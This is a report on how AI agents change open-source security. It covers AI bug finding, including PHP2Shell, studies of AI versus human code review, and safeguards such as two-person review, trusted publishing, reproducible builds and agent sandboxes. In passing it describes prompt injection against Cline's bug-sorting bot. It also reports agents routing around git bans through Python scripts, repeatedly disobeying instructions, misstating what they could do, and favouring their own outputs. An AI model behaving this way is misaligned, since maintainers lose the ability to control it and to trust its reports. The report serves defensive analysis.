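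So the reply works best for an old project with one careful owner who uses an agent for repairs and adds little new code. It is weaker for a project that grows ten times as fast as its owner can read, and it doesn't help much with a project that would once have needed several people to build it. Before agents, Steinberger would have needed a team to build OpenClaw so quickly, and some of them would have read each other's code.

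## Can AI reviewers replace human ones?

AI systems can already do much of the work of searching existing code for flaws. There is less evidence that they can decide whether a project should accept a new change, which is a harder job. Someone who searches old code can skip most of it and still be useful, because every real flaw they report is a gain. A reviewer has to judge each change, which requires knowing what the author was trying to achieve and whether the project wants it. If they approve a flawed change, users get the flaw in the next release.

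### Searching code that already exists

In 2026, AI-assisted searches exposed serious flaws in old projects including OpenSSL and PHP. PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October, the project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI said that AI had found them before attackers did.

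A person, though, noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how a PHP developer was fixing a problem found in a 2024 security audit, PHP's first external one in years, and noticed that a request could corrupt PHP's memory if it ran out of space at exactly the wrong moment. The team suspected that an attacker might be able to use this, but nobody could show how, and other flaws were more obviously dangerous. Each possible fix also had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many of other people's extensions. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

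AI-assisted researchers settled the matter by showing that attackers could exploit the flaw. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open source projects. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. Wiz, another security company, submitted its own report on 24 August.

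So a human reader noticed the fault, and AI helped show that it was an emergency. Showing how serious a fault is can matter more to a busy project than finding it, because maintainers then know what to fix first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. PHP's experience fits this only loosely. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, yet it credits the August reports with making the full danger clear.

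GitHub and its owner Microsoft have tested using AI to find flaws in six smaller projects. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports. A Chinese-language news story, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), explains how. A Microsoft model scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's security team removed the duplicates, and then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it, which took them about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had been released.

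"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so no more than about one raw finding in twenty became a report. The rest were not all false alarms, because some were duplicates, but a maintainer who received the raw list would have had to go through all of it. One ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At that speed, the six projects would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours for 2,000 raw findings, compared with 50 to 99 hours for the 99 checked reports.

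Microsoft's own tests of the tool, codenamed MDASH, look much cleaner. MDASH assigns separate AI agents to scan the code, debate the findings and check them, and Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes it as a step from research to everyday engineering. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Microsoft ran it on older versions of two Windows components, it found 96 percent of the known flaws in one and all of them in the other. Threatcop mentions an internal test in which it found all 21 flaws with no false alarms. The flaws in these tests were already known. The six projects in the pilot were closer to ordinary use, and seven people still had to sort the tool's output.

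### What happens after somebody finds a flaw

Finding bugs is "now the easy part", according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The company's engineers used OpenAI's Codex to compare similar projects and investigate differences in their behaviour, which exposed several flaws. They think methods like this reduce weeks or months of work to hours. Confirming a finding, judging its severity and writing a fix that a maintainer will accept have not sped up nearly as much.

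Daubois (2026), a member of the PHP security team, reports in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team had published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports since 1 July. The closed reports described something that was not a vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or did not work when the team tried them. About seven in eight of all these reports therefore led to no advisory. Daubois writes that ruling out a false report generated by a model takes as long as confirming a real one. The team still has a backlog, although it uses an OpenAI model to test reports and group those with the same cause. A person makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch.

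Daubois's team has some paid staff, unlike most projects. By 29 October, the public register of vulnerabilities had 88,601 new entries for 2026, 125.3 percent more than at the same point in 2025. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* notes that the people who deal with vulnerabilities in open source projects are mostly unpaid volunteers. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) adds that people without expertise can now easily find real flaws, and can just as easily produce convincing reports of flaws that do not exist.

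AI can write the fixes too, but not reliably. In the podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviewed Hoodlet, who co-wrote a study of AI-generated security patches. The *SecProbe* results also suggest that AI fixes are unreliable. Even paid experts can get a difficult fix wrong. PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

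A finished fix then has to reach the people who run the software, and attackers can get it at the same time. The PHP team had planned to tell everyone at once, but the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online two days before the planned date. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and that a software distributor then released copies containing the fix before PHP did. The foundation complained that attackers could study the repaired version while most users were still waiting for it. PHP brought its release forward by a day.

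Attackers did not carry out the wave of mass hacking that people feared. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. That is hard to judge, because the quick response may be part of the reason so little happened. But many servers will stay exposed. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions so old that the project no longer fixes them. The network company Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched.

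Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptography code for the Go programming language, writes that AI models are as good as almost any security researcher, and that maintainers and attackers can run the same ones. An outsider's report of a possible flaw is therefore no longer scarce. Judgement about which findings are real is scarce, and a maintainer can't delegate it to a stranger they have no reason to trust.

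This argument is stronger for Valsorda's projects than for most. A skilled maintainer who runs a model on their own code can quickly dismiss most false findings. Someone who built a library with an agent and has read only part of it may be unable to tell which findings are real, and would need help from the experts whose time is short. Even so, attackers will run these models whether or not the maintainer does, so a lone maintainer who never searches their own code lets someone else search it first.

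### Judging a change before it goes in

The largest comparison of human and AI reviewers is *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026). It covers 278,790 code review conversations from 2022 to November 2025, drawn from 300 GitHub projects that regularly used AI reviewers. Each conversation was attached to a particular block of changed code. When a reviewer proposed exact replacement code, the researchers checked whether the project had adopted it.

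Projects adopted 56.5 percent of the suggestions from people and 16.6 percent of those from AI reviewers. The gap is large, but AI reviewers also made far more suggestions. This table shows the rates, with the number of adopted suggestions that they imply:

| | Suggestions by people | Adopted | Suggestions by AI | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 25,673 | 56.5% (about 14,500) | 88,011 | 16.6% (about 14,600) |
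| Suggestions that fixed a defect | 616 | 53.7% (about 330) | 33,019 | 16.7% (about 5,500) |

People and AI reviewers therefore contributed almost the same number of adopted suggestions. Among fixes for defects, AI reviewers contributed about 17 times as many. This overstates their lead, because people often point out a defect by asking a question and leave the author to write the fix, and the table doesn't include such comments. AI review was still useful despite its low adoption rate, but somebody had to read five or six rejected suggestions for every adopted one.

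Rejected suggestions were not always wrong either. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7 percent of them and unnecessary in 16.4 percent. But in 24 percent the developer had fixed the problem another way, and in another 11.2 percent the developer said they had fixed it, although the researchers found no matching change. So in roughly a third of these cases, the AI reviewer had probably found a real problem. The sample excludes suggestions that everybody ignored, which may well have been worse.

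AI reviewers and people also commented differently. More than 95 percent of AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. People made such comments too, but 31 percent of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. People also shared knowledge about the project, and projects adopted about three quarters of the suggestions that included it, a kind AI reviewers rarely made. Questions about purpose matter for security in cases like Log4Shell, where the code did what its author intended and the useful question was why a logging library should do that at all.

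Reviewing an agent's code took people slightly more effort than reviewing a person's. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, and those about agents' code had 11.8 percent more rounds of comments, or about one extra comment in every five conversations. In one exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it could not create one. By contrast, more than 85 percent of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. Sometimes the author had made the change without replying, but in most cases nobody had acted on the comment.

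These figures are a limited guide to the current state of AI review. The data stop in November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The researchers also counted anything posted from a person's account as human, even if an AI had helped write it. Adopted suggestions were not necessarily good ones, since the researchers did not measure whether the code became more secure. Adopted AI suggestions added more lines and complexity than human ones, though by tiny amounts on average.

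Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, gives a more recent and more favorable account of AI reviewers. He writes on daniel.haxx.se that they can now often find another issue or two in a complicated change after people have run out of objections. They are sometimes wrong, but their points are usually worth dealing with before the change goes in. He also thinks human reviews are better in other respects. In curl, the AI reviewers work after several experienced people and 200 automated jobs, so his account supports using them in addition to those checks but provides little evidence of what they would catch as the only reviewer.

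### Is a second AI a second opinion?

When one person runs a project with agents, the likely alternative to human review is for one AI system to check another's work. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2,830,284 pull requests by coding agents in public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8 percent) had at least one review from an AI system. The number of pull requests with such reviews rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

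In 208,145 of these pull requests, or about 84 percent, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. Only 45,269 had a review from a different product, and some had both. The pattern varied widely by product. Copilot reviewed 95.7 percent of the Copilot pull requests that had any AI review, whereas other companies' tools reviewed nearly all of those by Claude Code. Zhong and colleagues found the same tendency in 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed an agent's code. In 94 percent of them, the agent was reviewing its own work.

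These counts don't measure the quality of the reviews. Three of the four products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare left 58 to 65 percent more comments on their own pull requests than on other products'. The difference came mostly from a small number of heavily discussed pull requests, and the products may have been writing different kinds of code. Reviews by another product typically began 1.2 minutes after the pull request appeared, but the two products may run on the same underlying model, which would make the second opinion less independent than it looks.

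Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time on a question with four options. Larger, more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. The questions were not about code review and the models are now old, so the 60 percent figure can't be applied directly to AI reviewers. But it is a reason to doubt that adding a second company's model gives a project an independent reviewer.

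A model may also prefer its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to judge news summaries, including some the models had written. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. Again, the task was not code review, where a failing test can contradict a reviewer's preference. Judging summaries is closer to the parts of review that have no test, such as deciding whether a design is sensible.

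If copies of one model share blind spots, the formula for combining reviewers implies that adding copies soon stops helping. Human reviewers share blind spots too, as the Chromium OS figures on unchecked input showed, so AI reviewers can be useful without being perfectly independent. An AI reviewer helps most when it misses different things from the person it works with, and Stenberg's experience suggests that it often does.

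The evidence is mixed on whether further searches of existing code will find new flaws. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same PHP flaw within two weeks, and several people have reported the same OpenSSL flaws within weeks of each other. If similar tools lead people to the same places, the next search is less likely to find something new. But AISLE searched OpenSSL for a year without finding the flaw disclosed in September 2026.

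### Flaws that somebody planted

It is easier to test whether AI finds planted flaws than accidental ones, because whoever planted them knows where they are. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, describes a test OpenAI ran in 2024, in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. A version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code caught more of these bugs than people paid to review the same code, but it also reported more problems that did not exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

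That is a good result for AI review, and today's models are much stronger. But the contractors inserted mistakes into short pieces of code and did not need to look trustworthy. Jia Tan had two years to build a record, and Collin later found nearly all of the changes from that time sound, so a human or AI reviewer who looked at each one separately would have been right to approve them. The OpenAI test also could not include an attacker who chose the flaw with a particular reviewer in mind. Anyone can study a public AI reviewer, which makes it easier to predict than an unfamiliar colleague.

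An AI reviewer also can't catch malicious code it never receives, however good the model is. An AI system that reviewed pull requests would not have received the code that the xz and event-stream attackers kept out of the public source. For an AI reviewer to help in such cases, someone has to give it the packages that users install.

*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) suggests a broader role for AI, in which agents could study public information about new contributors and keep checking their changes for suspicious behaviour, so that tired maintainers would not have to rely on trust. An agent might have noticed that many of the accounts pressing Collin to hand over xz had no history anywhere else, which Brian Krebs saw only afterwards. But the proposal is untested, and nobody knows how many honest people such an agent would accuse for each attacker it caught.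 Many honest contributors are new, use a pseudonym or complain about delays, so a detector that flagged them all would drive away the people that projects most need.

An AI reviewer can be targeted by prompt injection, as Cline's system for sorting bug reports was. A pull request can also deceive a person, but a person is unlikely to hand over a project's publishing credentials because of an instruction in a comment.

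### Reading everything, every time

The best argument for AI review is that people mostly don't review code. Ciocarlie and colleagues list "cognitive stamina" among the abilities of AI agents, meaning that an agent can apply the same scrutiny to the thousandth change as to the first. A human reviewer gets tired, goes on holiday, and trusts a colleague who has been right before. The review experiments strengthen this argument, because people caught far more flaws when researchers asked them to look for security problems. A maintainer will forget that instruction or stop noticing it after the fiftieth time, but an AI reviewer can receive it before every change without getting used to it.

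This argument is strongest for the projects that have the least review. Many popular packages had no reviewed code in any of the updates that Imtiaz and Williams sampled. For their maintainers, the alternative to an AI reviewer is no reviewer, so an AI that catches one flaw in five is a clear gain, provided they can cope with its false alarms.

The best argument against AI review is that a second reviewer must be able to block a change. A lone maintainer chooses the AI reviewer, writes its instructions, and can dismiss its comments or switch it off. This doesn't matter much if the maintainer is honest and careful, because such a person wants to know about their mistakes. But an attacker who has stolen the maintainer's account, or who is the maintainer, as in xz and event-stream, can merge whatever they like, and nobody else will read the AI's objection.

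AI review could also reduce the human attention a project still gets. People already skip checks when they assume somebody else has done them, as Mailman's users did. A page of detailed AI comments ending in an approval makes that assumption look much more reasonable. No study has yet measured how often a visible AI approval leads people to skip their own check.

The two arguments apply to different dangers, so a project doesn't have to choose between them. An AI reviewer that reads every change is probably better protection against honest mistakes than the occasional human review that most small projects get, and its advantage will grow as the models improve. It protects much less against a malicious insider or a stolen account if the person it checks also controls it, however capable the model is.

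People outside the project can escape that limit for code that is already public. OpenAI and Calif did not need a PHP maintainer's approval to search PHP, and a stranger can search a single-maintainer library the same way. This is the closest AI has come to restoring the readers that Raymond's successors took for granted. But these searches happen after release, mostly on projects famous enough for somebody to pay for the search, and reports about a single-maintainer library still go to that one maintainer.

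## Which other safeguards could do the work of a second human reviewer?

Several safeguards can do part of a second human reviewer's work, and a few stop attacks that a reviewer would miss, but none does everything a reviewer can. The most direct safeguard is a rule requiring a second person to approve every change, but a project with one maintainer can't follow it.

### The two-person rule

A project on GitHub can protect its main code by requiring someone else to approve each change before it is merged. The SLSA specification builds on this idea in *Source*, which sets out four levels of trust in a project's source code. At Level 1, the project keeps its code in version control. At Level 2, it also preserves the full history and evidence of who made each change, and at Level 3, the hosting service continuously enforces the project's own rules. Level 4 adds the requirement that two "trusted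 persons" agree to every change to the protected code. Their approval must cover the final version, so an author can't get a harmless change approved and then add something to it.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two trusted people it requires can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author is a stranger or a coding agent. A lone maintainer who reads every line their agent writes therefore counts as only one of the two.

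The rule guards against stolen accounts and rogue maintainers. Imtiaz and Williams point out that it also guards against a break-in to the publishing system that adds code nobody in the project wrote. These dangers come mostly from attackers, whereas the review studies were mostly about honest mistakes.

SLSA first left out the two-person review rule for lack of agreement, then restored it because it was the strongest control available against many ways of tampering with source code (SLSA, 2025). Companies often adopt the rule early, but small projects find it very hard, so SLSA requires it only at the top level and keeps the first three levels within a lone maintainer's reach. SLSA also suggests that reviewers focus on security rather than argue about variable names, and experiments by Braz and colleagues support that advice.

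A lone maintainer could recruit someone to satisfy the rule, but Lasse Collin took on Jia Tan as his second maintainer under pressure. A second account for the same person would satisfy software that counts accounts but add no scrutiny.

Scorecard, a tool that rates open source projects' security practices, shows how badly a rule requiring human review fits one person working with AI agents. According to its description, reproduced in Scoutflo's *Code Quality & Maintenance Key Elements*, it deducts seven points if one human change lacks review and another three if several do. A careful person working alone therefore loses all ten points on this check, although the same description acknowledges that reviewing every change is infeasible with one active participant. Scorecard deducts only three points for an unreviewed change by a bot, which is reasonable for a bot that updates version numbers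 but odd for an agent that writes features.

### Should an AI count as the second person?

Scorecard does not count reviews by AI, because they do not ensure that a second person understands the code if its author becomes unavailable. GitHub announced on 1 September, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that administrators could let Copilot's approval count toward the number a project requires. The feature is still a preview and is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and the approval lapses if somebody adds new commits. Where the feature is not enabled, Copilot only comments, usually in less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub.

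Where a project requires approvals, a developer who asks Copilot to write a change can't supply one of them, so another reviewer has to, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub therefore treats the developer and Copilot as one party in this case, though it can treat them as two when Copilot reviews the developer's code.

Linux kernel developers argued about the same question in May 2026, after an AI review bot called Sashiko added a "Reviewed-by" line to a patch. They use this line to vouch for a change. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that a bot cannot make a statement of opinion, which is how the kernel's rules define the line. He also said that 80 to 90 percent of Sashiko's findings were false alarms. Guenter Roeck (2026), another maintainer, replied that 80 to 90 percent of the findings he had seen were real, and that he trusted its feedback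 significantly more than human reviews. Both figures were rough impressions from people who maintain different parts of the kernel.

Kozlowski considered accuracy the less important point. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) treats adding one's name to a change as a binding responsibility. The kernel's tools send later questions about the code to the reviewer's address, where a bot may not answer. Vlastimil Babka (2026) pointed out that a reviewer also agrees that the change makes sense and the design is right. Laurent Pinchart argued in the same thread that inexperienced reviewers miss things but improve when corrected, while a bot does not learn from the conversation.

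Jonathan Corbet (2026) said he had human reviewers in mind when he worked on the policy, and suggested a "Scanned-by" tag for machines. Jani Nikula (2026) expected the graphics developers to keep requiring two human beings, whatever they recorded about AI. Sashiko's developer, Roman Gushchin, paused the tags and agreed to report clean results in ordinary text. The kernel's version 7.0 rules already forbade AI agents to sign off patches, so that a human is accountable for each one, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

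The kernel can require human reviewers because it has them. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma* (2026), Steve Francia describes working without them. He created Cobra, a library used in the command-line tools of GitHub and Kubernetes. Cobra had 118 open pull requests, and he had not meaningfully reviewed one in months. A vulnerability report in another of his projects, Afero, had been open since June 2025 without his noticing. He thinks an AI's answer within a day may be more respectful to a contributor than permanent silence. But when he left an agent running on two smaller projects while he went on a cruise, he returned to more than 120 pull requests containing about five distinct changes. The agent had opened them in his name, so a rule that compares accounts would have treated them as his own work.

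An AI reviewer can therefore replace the second person's reading of the code, but not their independence. SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot" if no one person can influence its identity or code alone. A lone maintainer can't control Copilot's code but, as the project's administrator, decides whether its approval counts.

In *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions* on frenck.dev, a maintainer of Home Assistant, which controls household devices, suggests a more modest use of AI. It can prepare a review and search old reviews for recurring comments, which the project can then turn into automatic checks. A lone maintainer can do this too.

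### Publishing without stored passwords

A publishing token is a password that lets a program upload releases to a registry. Worms such as Shai-Hulud search developers' computers for these tokens, and trusted publishing removes the need to store one. The maintainer tells the registry once which repository and which automated build may publish a package. When that build runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of where it is running, and the registry responds with a credential that expires within minutes. PyPI introduced the system in 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. In December 2025 npm also cancelled its old type of token, which never expired.

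The same build can attach a signed provenance statement. Adoption is growing but incomplete. PyPI reported at the end of 2025 that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for just over 20 percent of the files uploaded that year, and that 17 percent of uploads carried a signed provenance statement.

Trusted publishing helps only if a package can't be published any other way. The library axios already used it when attackers took over a maintainer's account in March 2026, but they published directly with the maintainer's credentials. Their versions lacked the provenance that normal releases had, which was a good clue, but ordinary installers did not check for it.

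Provenance also doesn't show that the commit was good. An attacker who controls the GitHub account can start a genuine build of malicious code, which then carries valid provenance. When one person owns both the repository and the package, the security of both depends on that person's GitHub login. A physical security key, which protects the login against fake login pages, is probably the most useful thing such a maintainer can buy.

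### Rebuilding the release

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Strangers can then check a release by building it and comparing the results, without understanding the code. Several people separately build each release of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, and sign what they get, so one person's compromised computer would stand out.

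Many ordinary builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a file that contains the build time. Debian's volunteers have been removing these differences since 2013, and in their tests more than nine in ten packages now rebuild identically. In July 2025 Google launched OSS Rebuild, which rebuilds popular packages on npm, PyPI and Rust's registry from their public source so that maintainers don't have to. It ignores harmless differences such as timestamps and publishes the result.

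What a rebuild can catch depends on what it starts from. Rebuilding Debian's xz package from the official release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, because the archive already contained it, but rebuilding the archive from the public repository could have revealed the extra code. Even a perfect match shows only that users received what the repository contains, so it would not have caught Heartbleed, which was in OpenSSL's public source.

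This is still worthwhile for a one-person project, because strangers can help without permission or the maintainer's trust, and their help takes little of the maintainer's time.

### Waiting before installing

A user who never installs a release less than three days old would have avoided the malicious versions of Nx, axios, chalk and debug, which were all removed within hours.

Some installers can now skip releases younger than a chosen age. pnpm, a popular alternative to npm's own installer, added this setting in September 2025, and npm's installer followed in early 2026. The security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten supply-chain attacks in November 2025 and found that eight had lasted less than a week. The setting applies whoever runs the installer, including a coding agent.

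One objection to waiting is that if everybody does it, nobody will notice the attack. Woodruff answers that security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear, and have a commercial reason to be first. Scanning works for crude attacks such as worms, but the xz backdoor took 33 days to come to light, so a week's wait would not have protected people who installed xz once the week was over.

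Waiting also delays repairs. A site that waited a week to install PHP's emergency fixes in October 2026 would have spent that week exposed to a flaw that attackers could read about. Users therefore need an exception for security fixes, but an attacker may try to disguise a malicious release as one.

### Sharing the work of reading

Mozilla's cargo-vet is a tool for auditing Rust packages. A project that uses it keeps a list of audits beside its code. Each entry names a person, a package version and a standard, such as "safe to deploy". When a developer adds or updates a dependency, the project's checks fail until someone the project trusts has audited that version.

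An organisation can import other organisations' audits instead of reading everything itself, and Mozilla and Google both publish theirs. If someone has audited version 1.4, the next person can read just the differences between 1.4 and 1.5. Auditors read the package in the registry, not the repository, so they see what users install. That would have closed the gap between repository and package that the attackers behind event-stream and xz exploited, though an auditor might still have missed the hidden xz code.

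Shared audits appeal to a lone maintainer because the second reader can be an outsider with no rights over the project. For example, someone at a large company reads the library because the company uses it, and everyone who imports the company's audits benefits. Users can then see a list of who has reviewed the code instead of hoping that someone has.

The list can make dependencies look better reviewed than they are. New users of cargo-vet normally exempt all their existing dependencies so that they can start, and some exemptions stay for years. A project can also choose to trust every release by a particular publisher, which saves time but would have exempted Jia Tan's releases. An entry shows only that somebody vouched for the code. With AI tools, one person could sign hundreds of audits in an afternoon, so it will matter more who the auditors are and whether they say how they worked.

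Linux distributions have shared this work for much longer. In Debian, a volunteer packages each program, and an update usually has to spend two to ten days in the development version without serious new bug reports before it moves on. It reaches the stable version only with Debian's next major release, about every two years. This delay did more than anyone's reading of the code to keep the xz backdoor out of the stable version.

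Distribution packagers check that a program builds, that its licence permits distribution and that it works with the rest of the system. They rarely read all the code in an update, and they did not catch Heartbleed. They can also introduce flaws, as a Debian packager did in 2006. Most JavaScript and Python developers bypass distributions and install directly from npm or PyPI.

### Limiting what code and agents can do

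Another approach is to assume that some bad code will get through and to reduce what it can reach. The systemd change that stopped loading xz by default did this by accident, and would have protected OpenSSH even if nobody had discovered the backdoor.

Package installers can provide a simpler safeguard. An npm package can include a script that runs automatically on installation, and Shai-Hulud spread through such scripts. Since January 2025, pnpm has refused to run them unless the user approves the package. Malicious code can still act later, when the developer runs the program, but installing the package no longer triggers it by default.

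Coding agents need similar limits, and Vyskočil and colleagues compare the options. Rules that forbid certain commands are weak because agents find ways around them. Some agents that could not use the version control program git reached the same functions through a Python script. Instructions are unreliable too, since agents sometimes disobey them, apologise and then disobey them again. A second agent can monitor the first, but the same trick may fool both.

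Terok's developers prefer to treat the agent as untrusted, so their system confines it to a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. Docker and NVIDIA make products with similar aims. The hardest thing to protect is the key to the agent's AI provider, because the agent depends on it but should never see it. The solution is to keep the key outside the container and let another program use it on the agent's behalf. Confinement protects the maintainer's computer and passwords, but the agent's code can still be flawed.

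GitHub has applied the same idea to what agents read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that limits an agent to material the project has already accepted, so instructions in a stranger's bug report don't reach it. Cline's system for sorting bug reports could not have used the strictest version of this setting, because it had to read reports from strangers.

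Limits also tend to loosen because they slow people down. GitHub used to treat Copilot like an outside contributor, so a human had to give approval before its changes could start a project's automated jobs. In March 2026 GitHub let administrators skip that step so that Copilot could get test results faster (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). A lone maintainer who leaves an agent working overnight has a strong reason to use this option.

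### Proving small parts correct

A programmer can write down exactly what a piece of code must do, then write a proof, which a computer checks line by line, that the code does so for every input, whereas tests try only some inputs. This method suits Heartbleed well because the rule that a reply never include more data than the request contained is short and precise, and no correct proof could exist for code that broke it. Microsoft's Hyper-V virtual machine software includes message-reading code with such guarantees, produced by a tool called EverParse. In 2025 Python's developers replaced the language's default hashing code with about 15,000 lines from HACL*, a verified library.

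Formal proof takes so much work that it has been confined to small, critical parts of software. The best-known example, the seL4 operating system kernel, has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took around 20 person-years. AI systems are reducing the work of writing proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small checking program accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who wrote it. This makes proof unusually suitable for one person working with agents.

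The maintainer still has to state the right requirement. A proof that the lookup worked as intended would not have caught Log4Shell, because the lookup did work as intended. A proof also doesn't cover the code around the verified part or show that users received the code that was verified.

A language such as Rust offers a much weaker guarantee for far less work. Its programs normally stop instead of reading past the end of a block of data, so Heartbleed would probably have caused a crash rather than a leak if the code had been written in ordinary Rust.

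### Paying people to look

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, pays for security work on open source software. For example, it has funded a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, who serves thousands of projects that could not hire their own. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies, which Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation will manage.

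Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, uses public money to pay for maintenance and audits. It had put more than €23 million into about 60 projects by 2025, and has started a fellowship that pays individual maintainers. It paid for the 2024 PHP audit, which led to the first sign of a PHP2Shell flaw but not to a decision about how to fix it.

These sums are large for open source but small compared with the amount of review needed. At the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's foundation charged in 2014, $12.5 million would buy 50,000 hours. Bressers's figures imply that about 6,500 npm packages have more than a million monthly downloads and a single maintainer. If all the money went to those packages, each would get less than eight hours of review in total. Francia, who received help from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, says it made a real difference. But the fund covers only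 about 200 projects, and he calls all such programmes together a rounding error.

Paying for a person's time can do more than paying for a single audit, because an audit covers one version and a paid colleague can also review later ones. For xz, the most useful payment would probably have been to Collin, years earlier, so that he did not need a stranger's help so badly. Jonathan Corbet's warning still applies, though, since well-paid maintainers also welcome capable strangers.

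### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes companies responsible for the security of the products they sell, including any open source code inside. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

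Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to choose components carefully and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open source component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

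The Act also creates a category with lighter duties, the open source steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to software meant for commercial use. From December 2027 stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine them. Individuals can't be stewards, and someone who publishes a library without making money from it generally has no duties under the Act, even if thousands of products contain the library.

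That seems the fairest arrangement, because the companies that profit from the library have to check it. But the Act doesn't require a second person to review each change, and it doesn't require manufacturers to pay the maintainer. Lone maintainers will probably receive more reports as 2027 approaches. Those with a tested fix will help, but the rest will add to the backlog that maintainers already struggle to read.

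### How the safeguards compare

The ratings in the table apply only to the cases as they happened, so "no help" for Heartbleed does not mean that a safeguard never catches an honest mistake. Several entries depend on users as well as maintainers, because a waiting period or a list of audits protects only the people who use it.

| Safeguard | Accidental flaw like Heartbleed | Hostile maintainer, as in xz | Hijacked account |
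|---|---|---|---|
| Second human approves each change | No help: a second person reviewed the heartbeat and missed the flaw | No help: Collin trusted Jia Tan, and part of the code was only in the archive | Likely to stop it, if the rule also covers releases: one account is not enough |
| AI reviews each change | Likely to stop it: a missing length check is the kind of flaw AI finds well | No help: the maintainer can overrule it, and it would not see the archive | No help: the thief can publish without asking it |
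| Trusted publishing and provenance | No help: the flaw was in the genuine source | Likely to shorten it: the hidden part would have had to enter the public repository | Likely to stop it, if the thief has only a stolen token and no other route is open |
| Reproducible builds | No help: an exact rebuild has the same flaw | Likely to shorten it, if people rebuild from the repository and not the archive | Likely to shorten it: a package with added code will not match its source |
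| Waiting period | No help: the flaw lasted two years | No help: a week is too short for a backdoor that took 33 days to find | Likely to stop it for those who wait: most such releases last hours |
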